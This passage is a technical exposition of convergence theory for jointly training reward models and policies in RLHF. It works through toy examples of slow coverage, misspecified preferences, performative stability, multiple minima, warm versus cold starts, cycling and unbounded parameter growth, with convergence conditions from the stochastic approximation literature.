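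In the mean field of the three-response example, an error in the score of response i decays at a rate of at most π_i/2, so a rare response's score improves slowly. The reward model's step sizes, n^(−0.6), add up to about 626 over the first million steps. If the response's probability stays at 10⁻⁴, its error shrinks by at most about 3% in that time. The theorem still guarantees convergence because the step sizes have an infinite sum, but no realistic run would be long enough to reach it.

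An error in the reward model can also reduce the data that would correct it. If a good response gets too low a score early on, the policy generates it less often, so it appears in fewer of the comparisons that could raise its score. A neural reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so updates from common responses can also move a rare response's score up or down without any comparison to check the result.

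Wolf and colleagues saw behaviour consistent with this trap. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the mean score from the large reward model did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which they attribute to falling entropy. When they instead restarted every round from the original fine-tuned model and sampled labels in the same way, they saw improvement in each round. However, a restart changes more than coverage, because it also discards any bad behaviour the policy has learned.

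Repeated training alone can cause this narrowing. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on how often its responses win, without a separate reward model. The paper assumes that people's preferences follow a consistent order, with larger margins between responses further apart in it. Under these assumptions, if engineers reset the reference policy to the current policy after every round, the policy's entropy falls to zero and all its probability goes to the top response. Keeping the reference partly fixed prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if the KL penalty is weak.

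Drawing some of the compared responses from a fixed source lets the reward model keep learning about responses the policy rarely produces, although in their analysis it does not stop the policy from narrowing. If a quarter of all responses come from a source that gives a particular response a probability of 1%, labellers will see that response in at least 0.25% of draws, whatever the policy does.

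If every response keeps a fixed minimum probability, coverage leaves the convergence guarantee intact, although convergence is very slow when that minimum is small. If a response's probability goes to zero, the guarantee is weakened at best, because the data no longer determine that response's score and λ(θ) becomes a set of reward models instead of a single point. Engineers can check for this by tracking the probability the current policy gives to good responses from earlier checkpoints.

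### Preferences the reward model cannot represent

The reward model is misspecified when no setting of φ reproduces people's preferences. The preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, for instance because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or they may follow it with a true reward that the network cannot express. In both cases the reward model can only approximate the preferences, and the best-fitting φ depends on which responses are in the training data.

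*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the responses when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The best-fitting reward still correctly predicts how often each response beats a random response from the current policy. When the policy changes, these average win rates change, and so do the scores. Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood but uses the policy's own log-probabilities as scores. If every response has some chance of being sampled, the fit is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This is because the fit must match the preference for a pair when nearly all the samples are of that pair, so a fit that is the same for all sampling distributions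 must match every pair. Collecting more labels does not remove the dependence, even in the limit of infinite data.

A small example shows how this affects joint training. One prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and the reference policy is uniform. People like the medium answer best, so the true rewards are (0, 1, 0). The reward model has a single parameter w and scores the answers as r = w·f with f = (0, 1, 2), so it can favour longer or shorter answers but never the medium one.

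For a given w, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective has π_i proportional to e^(v·f_i), with v = w/β. One number v therefore describes the policy, and a positive v favours long answers. The reward model's mean field is

h = 2[π₁π₂(σ(1) − σ(w)) + π₂π₃(σ(−1) − σ(w)) + 2π₁π₃(½ − σ(2w))].

Near w = 0 and a uniform policy, h is zero when w ≈ 0.46(π₁ − π₃). If the policy favours long answers, labellers mostly see medium answers beating long ones, so the best-fitting reward model penalises length. The best policy for a small w has π₁ − π₃ ≈ −0.67w/β. Fully optimising the policy and then fully refitting the reward model therefore multiplies w by about −0.31/β.

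**Alternating full fits.** With β = 1, w changes sign each round and shrinks to about a third of its size, so it converges to 0. With β below 0.31, w still changes sign each round, but a small w grows. At β = 0.1, w starts at 0.01, moves to −0.03, 0.09, −0.30, 0.82 and −1.00, and then alternates between 1 and −1. The policy then gives more than 99.99% of its probability to the long answer in one round and to the short answer in the next. Its average true reward is about 0.00005, compared with 0.33 for the reference policy.

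**Slow policy updates.** If the policy instead moves slowly while the reward model keeps up, it follows

dv/dt = Var(f) · (λ(v) − βv),

where Var(f) is the variance of f under the current policy. The best fit λ(v) always has the opposite sign to v, because labellers punish whichever extreme the policy favours. Both terms in the bracket therefore push v towards zero, from any starting point and for any positive β. With fresh labels, suitable step sizes and a projection that keeps v and w bounded, all five conditions hold and the pair converges to v = 0, w = 0.

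The policy doesn't have to move very slowly for the loop to settle. If the reward model refits completely but v moves only a fraction η of the way to w/β, each round multiplies a small v by 1 − η(1 + 0.31/β). At β = 0.1, the loop settles near zero whenever η is below 0.49.

However, the limit is the reference policy, so training brings no improvement. A policy optimised for the true rewards at β = 0.1 would write the medium answer more than 99.9% of the time. This reward model can't produce that policy, because it can only tilt the policy towards one extreme or the other, and any tilt makes the medium answer less likely. The convergence guarantee applies when policy updates are slow, but not under full alternation, which lacks the separation of speeds that the guarantee requires.

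Changing the data can also stop the flipping. If three quarters of the compared responses come from the uniform reference, the multiplier at β = 0.1 goes from −3.1 to −0.77 and the loop settles near zero. Keeping every old label also works, because the nth round makes up only 1/n of the data. But both changes lead to the same useless limit, where the reward model hasn't learned that people like medium answers. To learn this, it needs another feature, such as f², which would let it represent the true rewards and make λ constant again.

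Cyclic preferences cause similar oscillations. Chen and colleagues analyse three responses that beat each other in a circle, each winning with probability ½ + a. With a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, a policy that is fully re-optimised in every round does not settle when β is below about 0.58a, or 0.13 for a 73% win rate. Linearising a slow version of the same update gives a rotation that β damps, so the policy spirals in to the uniform distribution. If the reference follows the current policy completely, there is no damping and the uniform distribution is no longer an attractor, so the guarantee does not apply even to slow updates.

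They also simulated the full-update loop on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers on several attributes. Among the cases they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order. These counts don't measure how common cycles are in real preferences, because the researchers picked an attribute at random for each pair, which can create a cycle even if every rater is consistent. In the cyclic cases, a weaker penalty, more on-policy data or a more mobile reference made the oscillations larger on average.

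A direct test for misspecification is to fit separate copies of the reward model to comparisons from two policy checkpoints, then compare their predictions on the same held-out pairs. If these copies disagree more than copies trained with different random seeds do, λ probably depends on the policy, although poor coverage can also cause the disagreement.

### Stable and optimal pairs

When the reward model's best fit depends on the policy, there is a choice about what it should minimise. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they will face, and Wolf and colleagues apply it to repeated RLHF. Let D(φ) be the distribution of comparisons that arises once the policy has trained against r_φ, and let ℓ be the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data in D(φ) returns the same φ. It is performatively optimal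 if it minimises

R(φ) = E[ℓ(φ; y, y′)], with the pair (y, y′) and its label drawn from D(φ),

which takes into account that a different φ would have produced different data. If p_φ is the probability of a pair under D(φ), the gradient is

∇R(φ) = E[∇_φ ℓ] + E[ℓ · ∇_φ log p_φ(y, y′)].

Ordinary reward training uses the first term and omits the second, which measures how the loss changes because the data change. At a stable point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. The two-timescale theorem applies to the ordinary updates, so it can establish convergence to a stable pair but does not show that the pair is optimal.

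Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, include the missing term, which is the loss multiplied by the score function of the sampled responses. They study a DPO-like method in which one set of parameters both generates the responses and scores them. Their objective is convex when the data are fixed, and they prove convergence to its global minimum. It is no longer convex in general when the responses come from the current policy, and in that case they prove only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point.

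A stable point can even have a higher loss than the points around it, when each w is evaluated on the data it would produce. Suppose that people in the three-answer example instead dislike the medium answer, with true rewards (1, 0, 1). The multiplier becomes +0.31/β, so at β = 0.5 full alternation shrinks w by about 38% per round, and w settles at 0. The reward model's loss there is 0.693, the same as random guessing. At w = 0.8, the loss on the data that this w would produce is only 0.683. The policy then writes mostly long answers, which people do prefer to medium ones, so a reward model that favors length fits the data better.

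In this example, w = 0 is stable for β above 0.31 but is a local maximum of R for β below 0.62. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case with the same factor of two, in which retraining converges to the only stable point even though that point maximises R. *Performative Prediction* (2020), however, shows that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss is strongly convex in the parameters and changes only gradually with the data. Neural reward models generally lack that strong convexity.

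It isn't obvious that engineers should want the optimal point. Minimising R lets the reward model lower its loss by steering the policy towards comparisons that are easy to predict. In the modified example, moving from w = 0 to w = 0.8 raises the average true reward from 0.67 to 0.84, but the KL penalty subtracts 0.26, so the policy's true penalised objective falls from 0.67 to 0.58.

Research on performative prediction also gives a convergence condition for full alternation. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated refitting converges to a unique stable point if the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and smooth with constant L, and the data's sensitivity to the parameters is below γ/L. If any of these assumptions fails, convergence is not guaranteed. Wolf and colleagues argue that RLHF generally fails the sensitivity requirement, because a small change in the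 reward can greatly change the optimised policy. With an exact KL-penalised optimum and smooth scores, the sensitivity would be finite but grow roughly in proportion to 1/β, and their experiments used β = 0.0001. Failing the sensitivity requirement removes the guarantee for full alternation, but not the one for slow policy updates, which converged in the length example at every positive β.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids the sensitivity requirement by proving a weaker result, that a random mixture of models is stable however the data respond to them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a stable mixture as one whose average loss no single model could beat on the data the mixture produces. This can be a very weak property. In the original length example at β = 0.1, an equal mixture of w = 1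 and w = −1 comes within about 0.00003 of meeting it, because each policy has narrowed so far that nearly every comparison compares an answer with itself.

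## When many reward models fit the data equally well

In the two-timescale argument, the reward model approaches λ(θ), the parameters it would reach if the policy were held fixed. In the examples so far, λ(θ) was a single point as long as the policy kept sampling every response. In a large network, it is almost never a single point, because many settings of φ fit the same comparisons equally well. Which of them a run reaches can depend on where it started.

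### Why the minima come in sets

Suppose engineers fit a reward model with a billion parameters to the preference frequencies for 100,000 pairs of responses. Matching those frequencies imposes 100,000 equations on a billion unknowns. If any solution exists, the solutions usually form a surface with nearly a billion dimensions. The loss may also have separate minima that fit the data less well. Theorists often exclude such minima by assumption. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for policy training.

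Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, study such surfaces in bilevel problems, where the solution of an inner problem (here, the reward model) feeds into an outer one (the policy). The inner loss is flat along a surface of solutions, so its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has no inverse. The standard formula for how the inner solution shifts when the outer variable changes uses that inverse. Without it, the shift is not unique, because adding any movement along a flat direction to one valid shift gives another. The theorem requires λ(θ) to be a Lipschitz function of θ, but λ(θ) is not a function until one solution is selected for each θ.

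### Copies that give the policy the same update

Much of this multiplicity is harmless, because the policy's mean field g depends on φ only through the scores of responses that the policy writes. Two reward models that score those responses identically produce the same g, even if their parameters differ.

For example, a hidden layer with 1,000 neurons has more than 10^2567 orderings, which all compute the same function if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward changes the scores but, like subtracting a baseline, does not change g.

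In all these cases λ(θ) is a set, but g takes the same value everywhere on it. The slow equation is therefore still an ordinary differential equation, and the policy can converge to a point even though the reward model's parameters converge only to a set. The theorems below require this set to be bounded, but it isn't, because any constant, however large, can be added to the scores. Centring the scores removes that freedom, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters towards zero, limits the remaining freedom in the parameters.

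In the ideal case of unlimited labels, full coverage and preferences that the reward model can represent, every best fit is harmless in this sense. Harm comes from worse minima, or from a gap between the responses that labellers compare and those that the policy trains on. Such a gap is normal. In the loop of Asghari and colleagues, for example, the labeller sees only two of every sixteen responses.

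### Two histories, two policies

Take a reward model with two weights that scores a response as

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ counts the correct claims in the response and x₂ counts its confident sentences. People care only about correct claims, so the true weights are (1, 0). In every response that labellers compare, however, each correct claim comes in a confident sentence of its own, so x₁ = x₂. The score of such a response is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the labels fix only the sum, w₁ + w₂ = 1.

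Since the two features are equal, every gradient step on these labels changes both weights by the same amount. The difference w₂ − w₁ therefore keeps its initial value, even if the labels are noisy. A reward model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while one that starts at (0, 1) already satisfies the equation and ends at (0, 1). Both fit the labels perfectly, and we could not distinguish them by collecting more labels of the same kind.

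Now the policy generates a response that makes four confident statements, none of them correct. Its true reward is 0, but its features are (0, 4), so the first reward model scores it 2 and the second scores it 4.

Suppose the alternative is an ordinary response with features (3, 3), which both models score 3, and labellers never see the new response. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the log-odds of the new response converge to its score minus the alternative's. This difference is −1 under the first model, which lowers the new response's probability from 50% to 27%, and +1 under the second, which raises it to 73%. Training on the true rewards would lower it to 5%. The average true reward is 2.19 with the first model and 0.81 with the second, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy.

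**More informative labels.** Comparing the new response with the ordinary one adds a second equation, −3w₁ + w₂ = −3, and the two equations together give the true weights. To find where such labels are needed, engineers can train several copies of the reward model on the same labels from different starting points, then compare their score gaps on responses that the current policy writes. Testing on labelled responses would miss the problem because the copies agree there. Copies that share one pretrained network and differ only in their final layer may also agree on the policy's responses just because they share that network.

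**Weight decay.** Heusel and colleagues recommend weight decay to make the learners' equations locally stable, because it adds curvature to the loss. In the example it makes w₂ − w₁ shrink, so both histories lead to roughly (0.5, 0.5). The speed depends on the decay coefficient. With the step sizes n^(−0.6) used earlier, a coefficient of 0.01 shrinks the difference by a factor of about 500 in a million steps, whereas 0.0001 shrinks it by only 6%. The limit is now predictable but still wrong, because the new response gets a score of about 2.

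### Warm and cold starts

Vicol and colleagues distinguish two ways of re-solving the inner problem each time the outer variable changes. A cold start resets the inner model to the same initial parameters before every fit, while a warm start continues from the last solution. Reward models in joint training normally use warm starts. They show that the choice makes no difference if the inner loss is strongly convex and each fit runs to completion. It does make a difference when the loss is flat across many reward models that fit the data equally well.

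For a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. In the example above, it starts at (0, 0) and ends at (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. A cold start therefore always reaches the same solution for the same data, while the solution from a warm start also depends on all the earlier data.

Suppose that in every second round the labelled responses contain correct claims but no confident sentences, so their features are (c, 0). The labels in those rounds fix w₁ = 1 and leave w₂ undetermined. A warm-started reward model then moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0.25) and so on, approaching the true weights (1, 0). Its score for the confident but empty response goes 2, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and so on towards 0. With cold starts from (0, 0), the score keeps alternating between 2 and 0. Vicol and colleagues identify the warm-started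 procedure with the Kaczmarz algorithm, a classic method for finding a point common to several solution sets.

The memory can be large. In dataset distillation, the outer problem is to design a few synthetic training examples so that a model trained on them does well on real data. Vicol and colleagues limited the synthetic data to one image for a task with ten kinds of handwritten digit. The warm-started model classified 90.8% of the real digits correctly, compared with 30.7% for the cold-started one. The warm-started model had learned from the whole sequence of images produced during its run. A new model trained only on the final image from that run got 12.9%, little better than guessing.

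The experiment is only an analogy for RLHF, because the outer updates in distillation account for how the inner model will respond, which ordinary policy updates don't. But the inner model holds the memory, and a reward model trained continuously on changing comparisons could retain information from earlier ones in the same way. This memory can help, as in the alternating example, where the old data were informative. It also means that the final policy doesn't determine the final reward model, and that refitting from scratch on the final policy's comparisons could produce a very different one.

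Cold starts remove the dependence on history, but they don't make λ Lipschitz, which the theorem requires. A complete fit from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0) if even a tiny share of the labelled responses have features (c, 0), and at (0.5, 0.5) if none do, so λ is discontinuous where that share reaches zero.

### Staying in one basin

If the loss has several separate minima, it might be enough for the reward model to start near one of them and follow it as the policy changes. Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem for local attractors covers this case. It requires the reward model to eventually stay in a single compact set that lies in the basin of λ(θ) for every θ.

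This has two limitations. First, the reward model must return to the resting point after any small move away from it, and no point on a flat surface meets that condition. In the two-weight example, a reward model that moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) stays there. The theorem therefore covers isolated minima but not the surfaces that large networks have, unless weight decay or something similar gives them curvature.

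Second, Karmakar and Bhatnagar write that it isn't clear which verifiable assumptions would give a run even a positive probability of staying in the common region. They also point out that staying there is a much stronger requirement than the usual one, under which a single learner only has to keep returning to a compact part of the basin.

Results for single recursions are more encouraging. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) analyses the probability of converging to a chosen attractor without assuming that the iterates are bounded. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) study two opposed learners that share one step-size schedule. They prove that a run starting close enough to an attractor converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to one, if the steps are small enough.

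Karmakar and Bhatnagar explain why they couldn't extend such an argument to two timescales. On the fast timescale the policy doesn't change, so a small displacement of θ never decays. The pairs (θ, λ(θ)) to which the run is supposed to converge therefore don't form an attractor on that timescale, and the single-learner proofs require one.

### Gradients that jump or steepen

The Lipschitz condition on h and g fails in one way for networks with ReLU units and in another for almost any deep network.

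In a ReLU network, each unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of the network's output jumps too. The mean field averages over many responses, which makes each jump smaller, but the jumps never disappear because there are finitely many possible strings.

Smooth activation functions, which many language models use, remove the jumps. Heusel and colleagues treat networks with such functions as satisfying the condition, but when more than one layer is trained, the networks satisfy it only within a limited range of parameters. A simple example has two weights in sequence, u and v, so that the score gap between two responses is uv. If labellers always prefer the first response, the loss is −log σ(uv). At u = 0, its second derivative with respect to u is v²/4, which is 0.25 at v = 1, 25 at v = 10 and 2,500 at v = 100, so no single constant L bounds it for all values of v. Self-attention,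 which relates the tokens of a text to one another, has the same structure because it multiplies a trained query matrix by a trained key matrix before applying a softmax.

Smooth networks are still locally Lipschitz, meaning that every bounded region of parameters has its own Lipschitz constant. If the iterates stay within one such region, only that region's constant is needed, so the Lipschitz condition holds. ReLU networks need a different kind of theorem, which also handles sets of minima.

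### Following a set of possible motions

A differential inclusion is like a differential equation, except that it gives a set of possible velocities at each point instead of one. A solution is any path whose velocity always belongs to the set at its current point. At the kink of a ReLU unit, for example, the set contains every slope from 0 to 1. Yaji and Bhatnagar use one inclusion for each learner.

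If the reward model ends up somewhere in a set λ(θ), the policy's possible velocities are the values of g(φ, θ) for all φ in λ(θ), and all averages of those values. The averages are needed because the reward model might keep moving within λ(θ) while the policy hardly changes, and the policy then follows the average of g(φ, θ) over that movement.

The step-size condition is the familiar one, and the noise must average out over long stretches. In place of Lipschitz gradients and single equilibria, Yaji and Bhatnagar assume the following:

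- *Updates.* The possible average updates at each point form a closed, bounded and convex set. Its size grows at most linearly with the parameters, and limits of possible updates are themselves possible.
- *Fast set.* For every θ there is a bounded set λ(θ) that attracts the reward model from every starting point. Its size also grows at most linearly with θ. As the policy moves away from θ the set may suddenly shrink, but it may not suddenly expand.
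- *Slow set.* The policy's inclusion has a set Θ∗ that attracts it from every starting point.
- *Bounded iterates.* Yaji and Bhatnagar call this assumption "highly nontrivial" and leave conditions for verifying it to future work.

The conclusion is that θ(n) approaches Θ∗ with probability one, while φ(n) approaches the matching sets λ(θ). How much this says depends on how large Θ∗ is. In the two-weight example, suppose that a projection keeps both weights between 0 and 1. Then λ(θ) is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the new response can score anything from 0 to 4. Its log-odds v follow

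dv/dt ∈ p(1 − p) · [−3 − v, 1 − v],

where p is the probability of the new response and the square brackets denote an interval. The attracting set is −3 ≤ v ≤ 1, so the theorem places p somewhere between 5% and 73%. The best policy and the worse of the two histories are the two ends of that range. The real runs do settle at a point, because w₂ − w₁ never changes, but the theorem leaves open that the weights might drift along the segment and take the policy with them.

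The fast set can also be much larger than the set of minima. If the reward model follows dφ/dt = φ − φ³, its loss has minima at −1 and 1, but the smallest set that meets the assumption is the whole interval between them. This is because runs that start closer to 0 take longer to leave, so at any given time some have not yet reached a minimum. For a neural network, λ(θ) would similarly have to include poor minima and the paths leading away from saddle points.

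### Cycles that a difference in speed does not remove

A policy trained alone against a frozen reward model cannot cycle, because it climbs a fixed objective, but two models that learn together can. Hsieh and colleagues prove that a wide range of algorithms for min-max problems, where one learner minimises what the other maximises, converge to internally chain-transitive sets. In such a set, one can get from any point to any other by following the average motion and making arbitrarily small jumps. Resting points and closed loops are both examples.

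Some of these loops attract all nearby runs, even though no stationary point lies on them. In one of Hsieh and colleagues' examples, the objective is xy plus a small multiple of y²/2 − y⁴/4, with x minimising and y maximising. The only stationary point nearby repels runs, which end up on a loop of radius about 1.15 around it. In another example, a good, stable solution exists, but a repelling loop surrounds it, so runs that start outside the loop are unlikely to find it. In their tests, adaptive methods such as Adam also failed on both examples.

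All their algorithms update both learners at comparable speeds, so one might hope that two timescales would cure the problem. They don't. Give the extra term in the first example full weight, let φ be the maximiser and θ the minimiser, and make θ slower by a factor ε:

dφ/dt = θ + φ − φ³ and dθ/dt = −εφ.

For θ between −0.385 and 0.385, the fast learner φ has two stable resting points, one positive and one negative. While φ is at the positive one, θ falls. When θ drops below −0.385, the positive resting point vanishes and φ drops to about −1.15. θ then rises until it passes 0.385, where the negative resting point vanishes and φ jumps back up to 1.15. This cycle repeats forever. A smaller ε makes each round take longer but doesn't stop the cycle, even if the ratio of the step sizes goes to zero.

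The tracking works almost perfectly here, since φ is close to a stable resting point nearly all the time. But the requirement of a Lipschitz λ(θ) fails because each of the two branches ends. Yaji and Bhatnagar's result still applies if we replace the cubic term with a straight line at large values of φ to satisfy their growth condition. It places θ between −0.385 and 0.385, exactly the range the cycle covers.

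This example doesn't show that RLHF will cycle, because a reward model fitted to labels is not the policy's opponent. But the example's conditions are not unusual. The fitting loss has two minima, and changes in the policy eliminate first one and then the other. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur when large networks are trained.

When a reward model has many minima, the guarantee of convergence to a predictable point therefore doesn't apply unless all the minima give the policy the same update. A weaker guarantee still holds, provided that both networks' parameters stay bounded. The policy's parameters then approach a set that may be a single point or may contain an endless cycle.

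## Parameters that grow without limit

Nearly every two-timescale convergence theorem, including Yaji and Bhatnagar's, applies only if the parameters of both networks stay bounded. A reward model's parameters can grow without limit even when training seems to go well, because the fit to a set of preference labels may keep improving as the parameters grow.

### Why the argument needs bounded parameters

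The two-timescale proof compares the noisy run with the solution of an ODE, one stretch of training at a time. Several steps of this comparison require the parameters to stay bounded. *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) makes the usual assumption that the variance of the noise can grow with the square of the parameters, so the noise is guaranteed to average out only while the parameters stay within some range. A neural network's Lipschitz constants also hold only on bounded regions, and a sequence that grows without bound may have no limit points.

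An algorithm's iterates can grow without limit even when the ODE it approximates is stable. Solutions of dx/dt = −x³ converge to zero from every starting point. But the discrete update xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − n^(−0.6)xₙ³, starting from x₁ = 2, gives −6, then about 137, then about −1.3 million. Each step overshoots zero by more than the last because the step sizes shrink far too slowly to offset the growth in x³.

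Bounding the average size of the parameters is not enough to keep them bounded either. Mahadevan and colleagues give an example in which x(n) is √n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The average of x(n)² is 1 for every n, but if the draws are independent, the sequence is unbounded with probability one. They use the example to reject an earlier claim that two-timescale algorithms converge almost surely.

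Many papers assume that the parameters stay bounded. Deb and Bhatnagar note that Borkar's 1997 analysis does this, and that for a long time nobody had conditions for verifying the assumption. Mahadevan and colleagues list later papers that still make it, including Borkar's 2024 paper and work by Karmakar and Bhatnagar.

### A response that always wins

In a simple example, a reward table holds one score for each of two responses to a single prompt, and labellers always prefer the first response. The Bradley–Terry loss is then −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the first score minus the second. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it.

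If labellers compare this pair at every step, each gradient step raises the first score and lowers the second by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + e^Δ). The gap therefore follows

dΔ/dt = 2/(1 + e^Δ),

and starting from Δ = 0 the solution satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = 2t + 1.

The gap is about 4.6 at t = 50, 6.9 at t = 500 and 9.2 at t = 5,000. It grows more and more slowly but without limit, so the fast equilibrium λ(θ) does not exist.

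The policy's logits also grow without limit, although its probabilities converge because the second response's probability approaches zero. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives the first response odds of e^Δ, which equals 2t + 1 − Δ. These odds grow almost linearly with t, from 96 to 1 at t = 50 to about 9,992 to 1 at t = 5,000.

If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the KL coefficient.

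In a real run the growth is slow. With step sizes of n^(−0.6) for the reward model, t reaches about 626 after a million steps. The gap is then 7.1, and it grows to 9.9 after a billion steps. But the policy depends on Δ/β, so at β = 0.1 a gap of 7.1 gives odds of about 10^31 to 1.

People disagree about most pairs, but if a dataset has only one label for each pair, one response always wins in the data. Every observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, even where the true preference is 80%. Fresh labels avoid the problem as long as people sometimes disagree, because the mean field then depends on the true frequencies. The problem returns if training replays a fixed set of labels or uses an automated judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

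Ford proved in 1957 exactly when a reward table has a unique finite fit (up to a constant), and the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes his condition. With an arrow drawn from each winner to the response it beat, such a fit exists if and only if one can get from every response to every other by following arrows. If some group of responses never loses to the rest, raising all the scores in that group by the same amount never makes the labels less probable. A prompt with two responses and one label always fails this condition.

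Even when a network shares parameters across prompts, the loss may have no minimum at finite weights. Suppose engineers train only the reward model's final linear layer, and there are more features than labelled pairs. Unless the pairs' feature differences are linearly dependent, some setting of the weights scores the winner above the loser in every pair. Data with this property are called separable. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

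Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out where such a linear model goes. With a small constant step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore converges although their length does not. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically falls only like 1/log t.

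This growth gradually cancels the KL penalty. The best policy depends only on the scores divided by β, so training against scores that grow like log t is much like training against fixed scores with a KL coefficient of β/log t. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF still works because engineers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. When both models train together on replayed labels, the reward model keeps fitting as long as the policy trains, so engineers can't rely on stopping its training early.

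Engineers can check for this problem by plotting the average score gap on labelled pairs against the logarithm of the number of steps. A straight upward line, with nearly all training pairs ranked correctly, suggests separable data. The same curve seems to level off when plotted on an ordinary time axis.

### The Borkar–Meyn test

Borkar and Meyn's stability theorem (2000) makes it possible to prove boundedness from the mean field. *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods* (2022) still called it the only result based on the ODE method that proves boundedness instead of assuming it.

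The test looks at the mean field from far away. For a single learner with parameters x and mean field h, define

h_c(x) = h(cx)/c

and let c go to infinity. Suppose that h_c approaches a limit h_∞, and that the equation dx/dt = h_∞(x) returns to the origin from every starting point. If h is also Lipschitz, the step sizes are suitable, and the noise has mean zero and a variance that grows no faster than the square of the parameters, the run stays bounded with probability one. For example, h(x) = 5 − x gives h_c(x) = 5/c − x, which approaches −x, so the test is passed. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the limiting equation the "ODE@∞".

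Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions*, outline how to prove that the parameters stay bounded. They cut the run into stretches of about equal length on the learner's clock and divide each stretch that starts outside the unit ball by the size of the parameters at its start. If the parameters were unbounded, some of these rescaled stretches would get ever closer to solutions of the limiting equation, which shrink towards the origin. The parameters could then keep growing only by making arbitrarily large jumps within a fixed time, and the limit on how fast h can grow rules that out.

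The test is inconclusive for the pair of responses because the gradients are bounded. Neither score's average update exceeds 1, so h_c is at most 1/c, which goes to zero as c grows. The limiting equation is therefore dx/dt = 0, and points away from the origin stay where they are instead of returning to it.

The same thing happens if labellers prefer the first response only 80% of the time, even though the gap then has a finite equilibrium at log 4, or 1.39. The pull towards that equilibrium doesn't keep growing with distance, so rescaling shrinks it to zero. An older theorem by Gladyshev covers this case for a single learner. It requires the mean field to point at least partly towards the equilibrium from everywhere else, and to grow at most in proportion to the distance. When one response always wins, there is no finite equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply.

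A softmax policy has the same difficulty. If the scores are fixed, the reward part of its gradient is bounded. The KL penalty's part is bounded too. For two responses with logit gap v and β = 1, its size for each logit is p(1 − p)v, where p is the probability of either response, and this never exceeds about 0.22. Because both parts are bounded, the limit is again zero.

In a deep network without normalisation, the rescaled field can grow without bound instead. Suppose the score gap is a product of three weights, uvw, as in a three-layer network with one unit per layer. If the first response always wins, the average update of u at u = 0 and v = w = c is c²/2. Dividing by c gives c/2, which grows without bound as c increases. Updates that grow faster than the parameters can also overshoot, as −x³ did. Normalisation layers reduce this risk, because scaling up the weights just before such a layer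 leaves the output unchanged and makes the gradient smaller.

**Weight decay.** Adding weight decay with coefficient κ contributes −κx to the mean field, and rescaling doesn't change this term. If the gradient is bounded, the limiting equation becomes dx/dt = −κx, which returns to the origin, so the test is passed. In the pair example, a coefficient of 0.01 stops the gap where

2/(1 + e^Δ) = 0.01Δ,

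which gives Δ ≈ 3.9.

A more direct argument works when gradients are bounded. If no sampled gradient is longer than G, and the step size times κ is at most 1, the parameter vector never becomes longer than G/κ or its initial length, whichever is larger.

The three-weight network still fails the test, because its gradient grows quadratically and the decay grows only linearly. Capping the length of each gradient would restore the bound, but it would also change the average update, because it shrinks some samples' gradients more than others. AdamW with a nonzero decay coefficient has a similar effect, because it limits each coordinate's step and applies weight decay separately.

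Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar extend the test to differential inclusions, which ReLU networks need. The limiting inclusion must have an attracting set inside the unit ball that draws in every path starting in that ball. Their version also tolerates some bias, so gradient descent stays bounded and converges to a neighbourhood of the minima if its gradient estimates have a small enough constant error. But their result covers only one learner, and its mean field may grow at most linearly with the parameters, so the three-weight example fails this test too.

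### Boundedness for two coupled learners

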